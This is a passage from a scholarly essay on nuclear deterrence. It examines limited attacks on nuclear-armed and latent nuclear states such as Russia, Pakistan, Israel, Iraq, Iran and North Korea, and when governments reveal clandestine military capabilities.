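The main reply to arguments like Gottemoeller's is that nuclear weapons keep wars from growing but were never likely to stop every raid. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, made this case before her article appeared. He observes that both Russia and NATO have so far been deterred. Russia has not openly attacked the supply lines that run through NATO countries, although the weapons delivered along them have done it great harm. NATO has not joined the fighting, and its members sent more powerful weapons only gradually, watching for Moscow's reaction after each step.

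In South Asia, Yusuf and Zeb count six militarised crises since 1998 and no major war. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the absence of major war to "mutual confidence", meaning that each government trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. A shared fear of nuclear war supports this trust. In 1971, by contrast, India's army helped to split Pakistan in two.

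Other causes could explain the same restraint. Chyba concedes that Russia may be avoiding a war with NATO because it would lose a conventional one, and that its army is already busy in Ukraine. India's failure to invade Pakistan in 2002 also had a conventional explanation, described below. It is therefore plausible but unproven that declared arsenals limit the size of these wars.

Still, the reply fits the record better than the claim that deterrence has generally failed, and Gottemoeller accepts much of it in her exceptions. The main disagreement is over her advice to states without the bomb. She points out that nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from missiles and drones. But a government that wants the bomb usually fears invasion or overthrow, and none of the attacks in South Asia or Russia was an attempt to conquer a nuclear state. Even when Ukrainian troops seized part of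 Russia's Kursk region in 2024, they were not trying to reach Moscow. These cases are therefore little evidence of whether a bomb would have kept Russia out of Ukraine in 2022.

### How a state without nuclear weapons judges what is safe

When non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear ones, their leaders have often thought hard about the opponent's arsenal and tried to fight in ways that made a nuclear reply a bad choice. These attacks therefore can't all be explained by a belief that the weapons will never be used.

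A non-nuclear state that attacks a nuclear one can make a nuclear response less likely in two ways. The first is to keep the danger to the nuclear state small. A government gains most from using nuclear weapons when it might otherwise lose its territory, its most important forces or its hold on power, so the attacker avoids threatening these. The second is to increase the drawbacks of nuclear use. A nuclear strike might ruin the land being fought over, harm friendly or neutral countries, bring new enemies into the war or encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear state can add to these drawbacks by cultivating outside powers that would object.

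This implies that a conventionally weak state has more freedom to fight a nuclear power than a strong one does. The strong state has to hold back because its army could threaten the nuclear state's survival, which a weak army couldn't do even in an all-out attack. Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states should therefore occur mostly where the nuclear state also has much stronger conventional forces.

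Ukraine fits this pattern well. It can burn refineries and bombers, but its army cannot overthrow the Russian government. China and India apparently pressured Putin in 2022, which is the kind of pressure a non-nuclear state hopes others will put on a nuclear adversary. By the same reasoning, Ukraine's experience is a poor guide for a stronger attacker. NATO could not assume that Russia would tolerate the same strikes from NATO forces, because Russia would have to consider what might follow them.

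This evidence comes from disputes in which the non-nuclear state had already decided to resist, so it can explain how such states fight but doesn't show how many others were too afraid to resist.

### How one nuclear state coerces another

An attacker with its own nuclear weapons has another source of safety. Bowen's theory of limited conventional threats requires more than a military option that would succeed within set limits (on area, targets, size of force and time). The challenger also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the target would be reckless to answer a local defeat by escalating. He compares four cases in detail, counting the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961 together:

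| Threat | Workable limited option? | Strong second strike? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India against Pakistan, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Pakistan withdrew |
| India against Pakistan, 2001–02 | No | Yes | Pakistan gave little |
| Soviet Union against the US over Berlin | Yes | No | The US stayed |
| US against the Soviet Union over Cuba, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Soviet missiles left Cuba |

The two Indian cases are the most useful to compare, because the nuclear balance and the dispute over Kashmir hardly changed between them. In December 2001 militants attacked India's parliament, and India mobilised more than 500,000 troops to pressure Pakistan to hand over suspects and stop supporting insurgents. But India had no good way to use these troops. They lacked the helicopters for night raids on militant camps, and a ground offensive would have needed at least four to six weeks to take even small areas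 defended by bunkers and minefields. Pakistan's generals relaxed once their own troops were in place. Pakistan banned two militant groups, but it did not extradite the suspects, and infiltration into Kashmir continued.

By 2025 India had missiles and drones that could hit chosen buildings deep in Pakistan within minutes, without moving an army. In Bowen's terms, technology had given India the limited option it lacked in 2002. The four days of fighting did not show whether this will make Pakistan change its policy on militants.

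Bowen found thirteen demands between nuclear states that relied at least partly on a threat of limited conventional success. Only five worked, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. The result is neat, but the sample is small, and two of the thirteen cases come from the unfinished war in Ukraine. A bigger problem is that a military option looks much more workable once it has worked. In late May 1999, with the attack on Tololing failing, a careful observer might have said that India had no workable option in Kargil. The theory is therefore better for explaining past crises than for judging during a crisis whether a government's plan is safe.

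The theory also does not cover Ukraine's own attacks, because Ukraine has no second-strike capability. Its safety has to come from the limited danger it poses and from the other consequences Russia would face for using nuclear weapons.

### What stayed hidden

Although the arsenals were declared, both sides in each of these conflicts kept important secrets or held mistaken beliefs. In Kargil, Pakistan took the mountain posts by hiding its plan, but it misjudged how well Indian troops could fight uphill. In May 2025 the surprises came mainly from conventional weapons. India and Pakistan both used systems they had not had in 2019, and India lost aircraft on the first day.

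Spider's Web depended almost completely on secrecy, because a search of the trucks could have ended it. It is a good example of a clandestine capability, a technique that loses much of its value once the adversary knows about it. Ukraine's later long-range strikes depend less on secrecy, since Russia knows they are coming and still cannot stop them all.

In every case the attacker was also unsure of the threshold for nuclear use. Published doctrines do not settle this, because governments keep them vague on purpose and may not follow them. An attacker can try to find the threshold by taking small steps, as NATO did with its weapons deliveries, but it can easily draw the wrong conclusion from them.

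Suppose an attacker could take ten steps, each more severe than the last. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the target would not use nuclear weapons at any of them. Otherwise, the threshold is equally likely to be at each of the ten steps. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Steps taken without a nuclear reply | Chance that a threshold lies ahead | Chance that the next step crosses it |
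|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Each unpunished step gives the attacker better reason to think that the threats are empty. Yet each new step is more dangerous than the last, because the threshold, if there is one, must be at one of the few steps that remain. The danger could fall instead if the threshold were much more likely to be at an early step. A long run of unpunished attacks shows only that those attacks were below the threshold. Repeating them is therefore safer than escalating, but the run does not by itself make escalation safe.

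The two sides may also disagree about how severe an attack is. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's account of the May 2025 conflict, told BusinessWorld that Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's nuclear planning body is a mile from the base, so Pakistani commanders could have seen the strike as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, while Indian planners could have seen Nur Khan as one more air base.

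## Attacks on states whose weapons were hidden, doubted or unfinished

Unlike India, Pakistan and Russia, which are openly nuclear-armed, Israel, Iraq, Iran and North Korea have kept their rivals uncertain in different ways. Israel has nuclear weapons but does not acknowledge them. Iraq had no usable nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by 2003 but would not prove it. Iran had the means to build a bomb fairly quickly but had not built one. North Korea has tested bombs but hides how many it has and where it keeps them. Attackers struck Israel, Iraq and Iran but not North Korea. Their beliefs at the time help to show whether doubt about q, the chance that a target has a weapon it could use in reply, held anyone back.

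### Egypt and Syria attack Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel had never announced that it had nuclear weapons, but its neighbours had suspected it for years. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel built them (Fuhrmann, 2024, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*). In 1970 The New York Times reported that the American government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one.

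Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted to retake a small part of Sinai and draw the United States into negotiations. He contacted the White House on the second day of the war, according to the Center for Israel Education's *The 1973 October War*. The political scientist Paul Avey, quoted in a War on the Rocks review, finds that Egyptian leaders did think about Israel's bomb. They believed Israel would gain little from using it as long as their campaigns stayed limited, and they used back channels to tell others their aims were small.

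Egypt also had a conventional military reason to limit its aims. Its anti-aircraft missiles could protect troops only near the Suez Canal, and Israel had crushed the Egyptian army in open country in 1967. Egypt probably could have managed only a short advance even if Israel had no nuclear weapons. Syria mainly wanted to harm Israel and take territory, and there is less evidence that Israel's nuclear weapons affected its plans. But Syria, too, was fighting for land it had lost in 1967.

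Israeli leaders could not be sure that the attackers would stop there. On the morning of 7 October, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told commanders that "the Third Temple is in danger", meaning the state of Israel. Doran writes in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that Dayan suggested exploding a nuclear weapon to deter Egypt and Syria while Israeli troops fell back to the middle of Sinai. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Egypt had judged correctly that Israel would not use the bomb, but the risk was greater than Egypt thought.

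Many accounts also say that Israel armed its Jericho missiles with nuclear warheads as a signal to its enemies or to Washington. INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* calls this claim mistaken and argues that Israel did not use its arsenal for signalling at all. Israel's nuclear files remain closed, so the evidence is largely interviews and recollections. Whether or not Israel sent a signal, the attackers had made their plans before any alert, and those plans depended far more on what Israel would do with its weapons than on whether it had them.

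### Missile attacks on Israel

By 1991 there was much less doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, because Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona, had given photographs of its interior to a British newspaper in 1986. Iraq nevertheless fired about 40 missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, all with conventional warheads. Saddam Hussein hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven Arab states out of the American-led coalition. Israel held back at Washington's request.

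Iraq also had chemical and biological warheads. In a recording from January 1991, which American forces later captured, Saddam tells officials to have them ready for use against Israeli and Saudi cities. He never ordered their use. He plausibly feared Israeli nuclear retaliation, but the United States had also issued warnings, and Iraqi commanders may have doubted that the warheads would work. The 1991 attacks fit the idea that an opaque arsenal limits an attack without preventing it, but they don't prove that it does.

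Iran first attacked Israel directly on 13 April 2024, launching more than 300 drones and missiles after Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria. It attacked again on 1 October, firing about 180 ballistic missiles after Israel killed leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), by a former American intelligence official, finds that Iran gave warning before the April attack and struggled with a dilemma both times, because a weak attack would fail and a very successful one might bring retaliation it could not handle. This looks like deterrence, but the retaliation Iran had most reason to expect was conventional. Israel retaliated that way on 26 October, destroying air defences and missile factories.

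The restraint ended after 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States began a much larger war on Iran. Grajewski's *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) records that Iran immediately fired at Israel, American bases and American allies. On 21 March its missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad and injured more than 100 people, 11 of them seriously. Ya Libnan's *Over 100 injured, 11 seriously, in Iranian missile strikes near Israeli Dimona* (2026) reports that Iranian state media said the target was the nuclear centre about 10 kilometres outside Dimona, in retaliation for an attack that day on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had no indication of damage to the centre.

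Iran had little doubt that Israel was armed. It targeted Dimona because of the weapons, and its state media still threaten the site. In November, Press TV's *How renewed US-Israeli aggression against Iran could put Israeli nuclear infrastructure in the crosshairs* (2026) warned that Iran might strike it if Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites again.

Part of the explanation is that, as Fuhrmann points out, a threat works only if the other side expects to be safe when it complies. By March 2026 Israel and the United States had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and were trying to bring down his government. Holding back would not have ended the war, so Iran had less reason to do it. Israel's weapons might still have deterred something worse, such as a chemical attack, but nothing in the public record shows that Iran considered one.

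The war also showed that Israel will accept heavy missile fire without using nuclear weapons. Large-scale air attacks on civilians were among the four triggers for nuclear use that Avner Cohen suggested, yet Israel answered every Iranian salvo with conventional weapons. Major fighting stopped with a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran fired again on 7 June after an Israeli strike on Beirut, calling it a warning. Donald Trump reportedly urged Israel not to respond at all (Space War, *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce*).

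### Iraq: real doubt in 1991, a bluff in 2003

The United States faced a more uncertain target in Iraq. Before the ground campaign of 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device and use it on coalition troops in the desert. Iraq had no such device, but after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam had started a crash programme to build a crude bomb by April 1991.

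Fuhrmann uses this episode to illustrate deterrence by doubt. It shows the doubt well, but it is weak evidence of deterrence because the coalition attacked anyway. The ground war began on 24 February and freed Kuwait within four days. The coalition stopped short of Baghdad, but it had reasons besides this doubt, including a United Nations mandate that covered only Kuwait.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War and kept poor records of the destruction. For the next 12 years it could not, or would not, satisfy inspectors that the weapons were gone. When the United States invaded in 2003, it captured large numbers of Iraqi documents and recordings, and many of the officials who had produced them. Historians therefore know much more about Iraq's reasoning than about that of the other states in this section.

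The captured evidence supports two explanations for why Saddam would not remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons. One is that he was bluffing. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid told American interviewers that Saddam had admitted to colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, but had refused to make this clear to the world because it might encourage Israel to attack. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. The phrase "deterrence by doubt" comes from one of his generals, Raad al-Hamdani, who used it to describe this policy.

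The other explanation is that Iraq tried to come clean and failed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi records, describes a "cheater's dilemma" in which each admission about the past showed that earlier statements had been false, so honesty brought more suspicion instead of relief. Efforts to comply could also backfire. In 2002 an Iraqi officer ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions, apparently to clear away traces of old programmes. American intelligence intercepted the order and took it as proof of concealment.

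The two explanations are compatible, since Saddam could have wanted to satisfy Washington while keeping Tehran unsure. But the evidence for the bluff comes mainly from what prisoners said afterwards, and Saddam had an interest in presenting a disastrous policy as a clever one. There is also no good evidence that Iran was planning an attack that the bluff could have prevented.

Iraq meant the doubts about its weapons for another audience, but they made an American attack easier to justify. US intelligence estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and no nuclear weapon yet, but would probably have one within the decade. In the combined test from the section on hidden strength, u (the chance that there was something worth destroying) was high, while q for nuclear weapons was close to zero. American troops invaded even though they expected chemical attacks,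 and they carried protective suits.

### How a state might deter without a bomb

A latent capability is the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having built them. Fuhrmann identifies three ways in which it might discourage an attack:

| Mechanism | The threat | When the attacker would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | "Attack us and we will build the bomb" | After a delay |
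| Deterrence by delayed attack | "We will build the bomb and use it on you" | After a delay |
| Deterrence by doubt | "We may already have the bomb" | Possibly at once |

A Yugoslav general made the first kind of threat in 1977, when he said that whether his country started making atomic bombs depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Japan is Fuhrmann's example of the second. Nobody thinks it has a bomb, but China or North Korea might worry that it would build one in a long war.

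The delay greatly weakens the first two mechanisms. An attacker may not think that far ahead, may care less about a distant loss than an immediate one, or may expect to destroy the programme before the target can finish a weapon. Building the bomb would also cost the target a lot of money and bring sanctions, so the threat may not be believable. And the programme can frighten other states into attacking.

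Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence can nevertheless work under three conditions. The state must be able to make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. It must have a lot at stake, so that others believe it would accept the consequences of arming. And it must be able to reassure them that it will not arm if they leave it alone. Meeting the first condition makes the third harder to meet, because each step that shortens the time to a bomb makes promises of restraint harder to believe.

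### Iran's threats and what became of them

Iran seemed well placed to try this strategy. By October 2023 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken longer, and American intelligence agencies believed that Iran was not doing the main work required.

Iran's leaders had some success at first. The United States declined to censure Iran at IAEA meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. It was also slow to retaliate against Iranian-backed militias, which had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024. The same fear probably contributed to this delay, although Washington also wanted to stop the war in Gaza from spreading. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the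 country had already "achieved such deterrence" without a bomb.

In April, after Iran's first missile attack on Israel and before Israel responded, a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards warned that an attack on nuclear sites would make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Others repeated the threat for weeks. Israel's response hit only the air defences that protected one nuclear site, and Iranian leaders may have concluded that the threat had worked.

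Over the following months Iran lost much of what had protected the programme. An Israeli air campaign killed Hezbollah's leadership and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. In October Israel destroyed all of Iran's best air defence systems, along with machines for making missile fuel. Brewer notes that Iranian officials then made fewer nuclear threats, even though the programme was in more danger. He infers that they had come to think such threats were more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one.

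Iran secretly moved closer to a nuclear weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw its scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a bomb. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking at ways to build a crude device more quickly, though neither intelligence service believed that Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Israel attacked in June 2025, and Netanyahu defended the attack by saying that Iran might have been a year from a bomb or only a few months. The United States joined the attack and bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

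The attackers thus believed with some confidence that Iran did not have a bomb. Brewer suggests that good intelligence also made Israel confident it would notice any attempt to finish one. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, accurate intelligence often leads to restraint because it discourages the target from building. In Iran's case it made an attack look safer, because Iran had kept working and its enemies could see its progress.

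### Why a more advanced programme was less safe

A threat to build the bomb deters only if an attack would make the bomb *more* likely. Suppose an attacker would count a nuclear-armed Iran as a loss of 100. It compares the chance of a bomb if it holds back with the chance if it attacks, then subtracts the cost of conventional retaliation. With invented numbers:

| Target | Chance of a bomb, no attack | Chance of a bomb after an attack | Cost of retaliation | Net value of attacking |
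|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant programme, strong missiles and allies | 10% | 30% | 40 | −60 |
| Advanced programme, strong missiles and allies | 50% | 30% | 40 | −20 |
| Advanced programme, weak missiles and allies | 50% | 30% | 15 | +5 |

In the first row, an attack would anger the target into building a weapon that it probably would not have built otherwise. In the second, the attacker already thinks a bomb is likely, so the threat to build one no longer deters it and only conventional retaliation prevents an attack. In the third, conventional retaliation no longer prevents one either. This is similar to Brewer's explanation of Iran's failure, which is that its conventional forces were weak and its programme was advanced enough to worry its enemies but still vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack.

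The example leaves out American politics, which mattered a great deal. Israel considered hitting Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 but did not. Brewer gives more weight to the Biden administration, which urged Israel to avoid those sites, than to fear of provoking Iran into building a bomb. Israel attacked eight months later under an American president who approved. The threat that Iran would respond by building a bomb had not become much weaker in the meantime, so the change of president probably better explains the timing.

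### Did Iran disprove the theory?

Brewer argues that Iran met Fuhrmann's conditions, with some doubt about the third, and should therefore have deterred an attack. Iran could make fissile material, its stakes were very high, and its programme was not unambiguously military because its leader had not decided to build a weapon. If Brewer is right, the theory failed its most important test when Iran was attacked anyway.

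*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) is an August 2026 interview with War on the Rocks about an article Fuhrmann had written the year before. He keeps the same three conditions from his theory and still thinks that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are best placed to meet them. All three can make fissile material, and hardly anybody thinks they have a secret bomb project.

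Whether Iran counts against the theory depends on what reassurance means. If it means only that the leader has given no order to build a bomb, Iran arguably met the condition. If rivals must also believe that no order is coming, Iran failed badly. The second meaning fits the logic of deterrence better, because an attacker acts on its own expectations. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because any attack can be taken as evidence that the state failed to reassure its enemies.

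The cases of Germany, the Netherlands and Japan will not soon settle whether latent nuclear capability deters attack, because all three are allies of the United States, which gives their rivals a separate reason to leave them alone. Broader studies disagree with each other. According to Brewer's summary of the literature, Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with latent capabilities were less likely to become targets in disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency increased the risk of preventive pressure. Tristan Volpe thinks the benefits of latency peak at a middle level, where a state can make fissile material but can still credibly promise to stop.

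In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a success to copy. That leaves open whether a government in Iran's position should stop its nuclear program earlier or go on to build a weapon.

### Iran after the attacks

The June 2025 strikes did great damage but left Iran's most highly enriched uranium buried in tunnels that American bombs could not reach. Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. By February 2026 the IAEA had not seen the stockpile for eight months, and outsiders knew much less about the programme than before the first attack.

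This extra doubt did not prevent the second attack. The 2026 war was also about more than the nuclear programme. Brewer links it to Iran's weakness, mass protests against its government and signs that Iran was rebuilding its forces. The attackers showed no sign of thinking that Iran might already have a bomb. If they had thought so, trying to overthrow its government would have been extremely reckless, because a government has least to lose by using a bomb when it is about to be overthrown.

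Doubt about the uranium has since grown. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or in what condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it holds nuclear material. Since the 2026 war began, IAEA inspectors have been allowed into only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station.

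Western governments responded by demanding access. At an IAEA meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Washington has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran says it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb what they inspect. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, keeping inspectors out might protect a weak state. But the doubt about Iran concerns material for an unfinished weapon, so it could just as easily be a reason for a third attack. The American secretary of state said in November that no further military action was needed, but he credited economic pressure, not fear of an Iranian bomb.

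### North Korea: tested weapons in hidden places

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and has shown that its missiles can fly far enough to reach the United States. Its rivals don't know exactly how many warheads it has, how reliable they are or where all the launchers are. No state has openly attacked its territory since the Korean War. Fuhrmann considers it obvious to any American official that an attack might lead to nuclear war if a first strike could not destroy every weapon.

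That condition is hard to meet against a small, mobile arsenal. Suppose North Korea had 30 missiles and an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances were independent, at least one missile would survive 79 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 26 percent of the time. These figures are invented and apply only if the attacker knows how many missiles there are. Albertson, Amato and colleagues observe that North Korea's missiles have become more reliable and better able to survive, so its position has probably improved.

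North Korea went through its most vulnerable years, before its first nuclear test, without being attacked. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea was making plutonium, but decided to negotiate. A major worry was that North Korean artillery would shell Seoul in a conventional war. China was also bound by treaty to defend North Korea. The same artillery and the same ally still protect the country, which makes it harder to conclude from a comparison with Iran that a finished bomb made the difference.

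Nuclear weapons have very likely added to that protection, especially against an invasion to remove Kim Jong Un. But no government has published records showing that it planned an attack on North Korea after 2006 and dropped the plan because of the bomb. Nor have the weapons ended violence on the peninsula, where North Korea probably sank the *Cheonan*.

### How often doubt has really been tested

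Few of these cases test whether doubt about a state's weapons deters attack, because most of the attackers thought they knew whether the target had nuclear weapons. Israel's attackers generally assumed that it did, while Iran's assumed that it did not. The clearest test is the Gulf War of 1991, when American commanders feared that Iraq might have a nuclear bomb and attacked anyway. North Korea around 2002 is another possible case, since American officials thought it had a couple of untested weapons and did not attack, but the threat its artillery posed to Seoul would have been enough to explain their restraint.

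The coalition's 1991 attack on Iraq is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström's model, because the coalition had a great deal to gain and seems to have thought an Iraqi bomb unlikely. Iraq's later bluff was not bound to fail in theory either. It was aimed at Iran and Israel, and neither invaded. But Saddam could not keep up the bluff towards his neighbours while convincing the United States that he had no such weapons.

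There is better evidence that suspicion of an unfinished programme encourages preventive attack. Besides the attacks on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In all four cases the attackers thought the target had no nuclear weapon yet. But suspicion alone was not enough to cause an attack. India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and decided against it, as did the United States with North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The target's ability to retaliate without nuclear weapons seems to matter most. Iran's enemies attacked after its allies and air defences had been badly weakened, and North Korea's enemies never had a comparable opportunity.

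Even this pattern is drawn from a handful of decisions, several of them made by successive Israeli governments facing the same region. Attackers also have more than one motive and tend to emphasise the most respectable one. Iraq's files are open only because it lost a war, and those of Israel, Iran and North Korea remain largely closed.

### Would Israel have been safer with a declared arsenal?

Israel's record of deterring attacks does not look clearly worse than that of states with declared arsenals. Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel had occupied, much as Argentina seized British islands and Pakistan seized Indian mountain posts. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and aimed at a nuclear site, while Ukraine burned Russian refineries and nuclear-capable bombers. Gottemoeller, writing in Foreign Affairs, groups Israel with the declared powers for this reason. In each case the attacker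 expected the target not to use its nuclear weapons.

A declared arsenal would let Israel state its thresholds openly, but Ukraine struck Russia even though Russia had stated its own. The Vanunu photographs also provide a rough test of whether reducing doubt deters attack. They removed much of the remaining doubt about Israel's weapons without an official announcement, yet Iraq fired missiles at Israel five years later. However, no state's army has tried to take territory from Israel since 1973. Better knowledge of its weapons could be the reason, but Israel's peace with Egypt and its conventional strength explain this at least as well.

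Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may have more to do with proliferation than with limited attack. INSS notes that some of the leaders who adopted this policy feared that open nuclear deterrence would make Israel less secure. They had reason to worry, because an announcement would have put pressure on neighbours to respond. Nasser had promised to match an Israeli bomb, and in 1974 the Shah of Iran hinted that his country would arm if others in the region did. Egypt never built a bomb, but Iran spent decades acquiring the means to build one even though Israel had said nothing.

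## Secret means of weakening a rival's arsenal: archives and wargames

Israel, Iraq, Iran and North Korea hid facts about their own weapons. A state can also hide its ability to make a rival's weapons useless, for instance by tracking submarines their owner thinks nobody can find or breaking into the computers that carry launch orders. In the attacker's test, this ability lowers q, the chance that the target has a weapon it could use in reply. But only the attacker knows that q has fallen, so the target keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

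### Why a secret weapon makes a poor threat

Unlike most weapons, a clandestine capability may stop working once an enemy learns of it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea's engineers learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, they could fix them.

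The owner of such a capability can keep it secret, announce it or prove it. A secret capability deters nobody. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Doomsday Machine fails as a deterrent because Soviet leaders switch it on before telling anyone. An announcement without proof sounds like a bluff. Proof is more convincing, but it may show the rival what to fix. If the rival fixes it, the owner loses both the military advantage and the deterrent.

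### When it pays to reveal

Scholars used to think that states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, thought that a new technology was worth most if its owner saved it for a war. Green and Long think this needs qualifying for long peacetime competitions, in which governments spend decades trying to impress rivals and allies. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, they argue that a state is more likely to show a secret capability under two conditions:

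- The state could replace the capability, because it has or could develop another way to do the same job.
- It is doubtful that the adversary could respond with countermeasures, perhaps because they would be expensive or its armed forces would resist the change.

A rough sum shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a capability would be worth 100 in a war, and revealing it would bring a political gain of 20. The expected loss from revealing it is 100, multiplied by the chance that the rival counters it and by the share of its value that the owner could not replace. If both are 90 percent, the loss is 81 and the owner should keep quiet. If they are 20 and 30 percent, the loss is only 6. One condition can be enough: if the rival is certain to counter the capability but the owner could replace nine-tenths of it, the loss is 10, which is still less than the gain. (All these numbers are invented.)

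### The Cold War cases

In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this ability secret because it feared the Soviet Union would respond, for example by building quieter submarines, but a spy ring gave the secret away. Green and Long write that the Soviet Union then responded as feared, and that the United States needed years to recover even part of its lost advantage. Cote, in *The Third Battle*, calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American anti-submarine warfare, and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity".

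The Soviet navy also changed where it kept its submarines. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to sail close to the American coast. Later missiles could have been fired from almost anywhere, yet the submarines stayed nearer home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Holmes attributes this partly to better Western tracking and partly to an old Soviet preference for defence. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that during the Cold War American officials found ways to let Moscow know, without giving away the most important details, that they could sink its missile submarines.

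Two cases from the early 1980s illustrate the two conditions more directly. The United States never hinted to Moscow about CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long think it kept quiet because the programme was valuable and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so in the mid-1980s. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, by contrast, Washington published its recordings of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. It had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their radio procedures.

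A government can sometimes escape the dilemma by deceiving its rival about how a capability works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, and apparently fed Soviet spies false technical information about them. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter them. This is consistent with the deception having worked, though Soviet engineers might have failed even with accurate information.

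These cases fit the theory, but historians can study only secrets that were revealed, leaked or stolen. Capabilities that both sides still keep quiet about are missing from the record, so nobody can work out how often states choose to reveal what they have. The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence, and the details of the program remain sketchy. There is also little evidence of what the revelations achieved. Knowing about stealth aircraft or submarine tracking may have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but no Soviet decision in these cases can be traced to that knowledge.

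### Criticisms of the theory

Holmes objects that Green and Long use the word "capability" for equipment, when it should mean the ability to do something. The distinction matters because a navy might show that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding how its missiles find them, so a government often has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. Holmes also points out that a secret weapon is hard to practise with and may therefore perform worse in a war than its owner expects. This is a serious problem for a clandestine capability, because the owner's confidence may rest on very few realistic tests.

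In an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised another risk, that the technology could spread (Allison, Herzog and colleagues 2020, *Correspondence*). A rival that learns about a technique may copy it as well as counter it, and so may other states. The rough sum above includes only the loss from countermeasures. If copying is easy, the owner must also subtract the harm that copies could do to its own forces, which could make revealing the technique a mistake even when both of Green and Long's conditions hold.

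### Revealing a new weapon during a crisis

Green and Long's theory is about long competitions. In December 2024 the think tank CSIS published a study of the same choice during a crisis, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. It uses a formal model of bargaining between two great powers, so it has no players and no sample. The model gives a state three reasons to reveal a new weapon:

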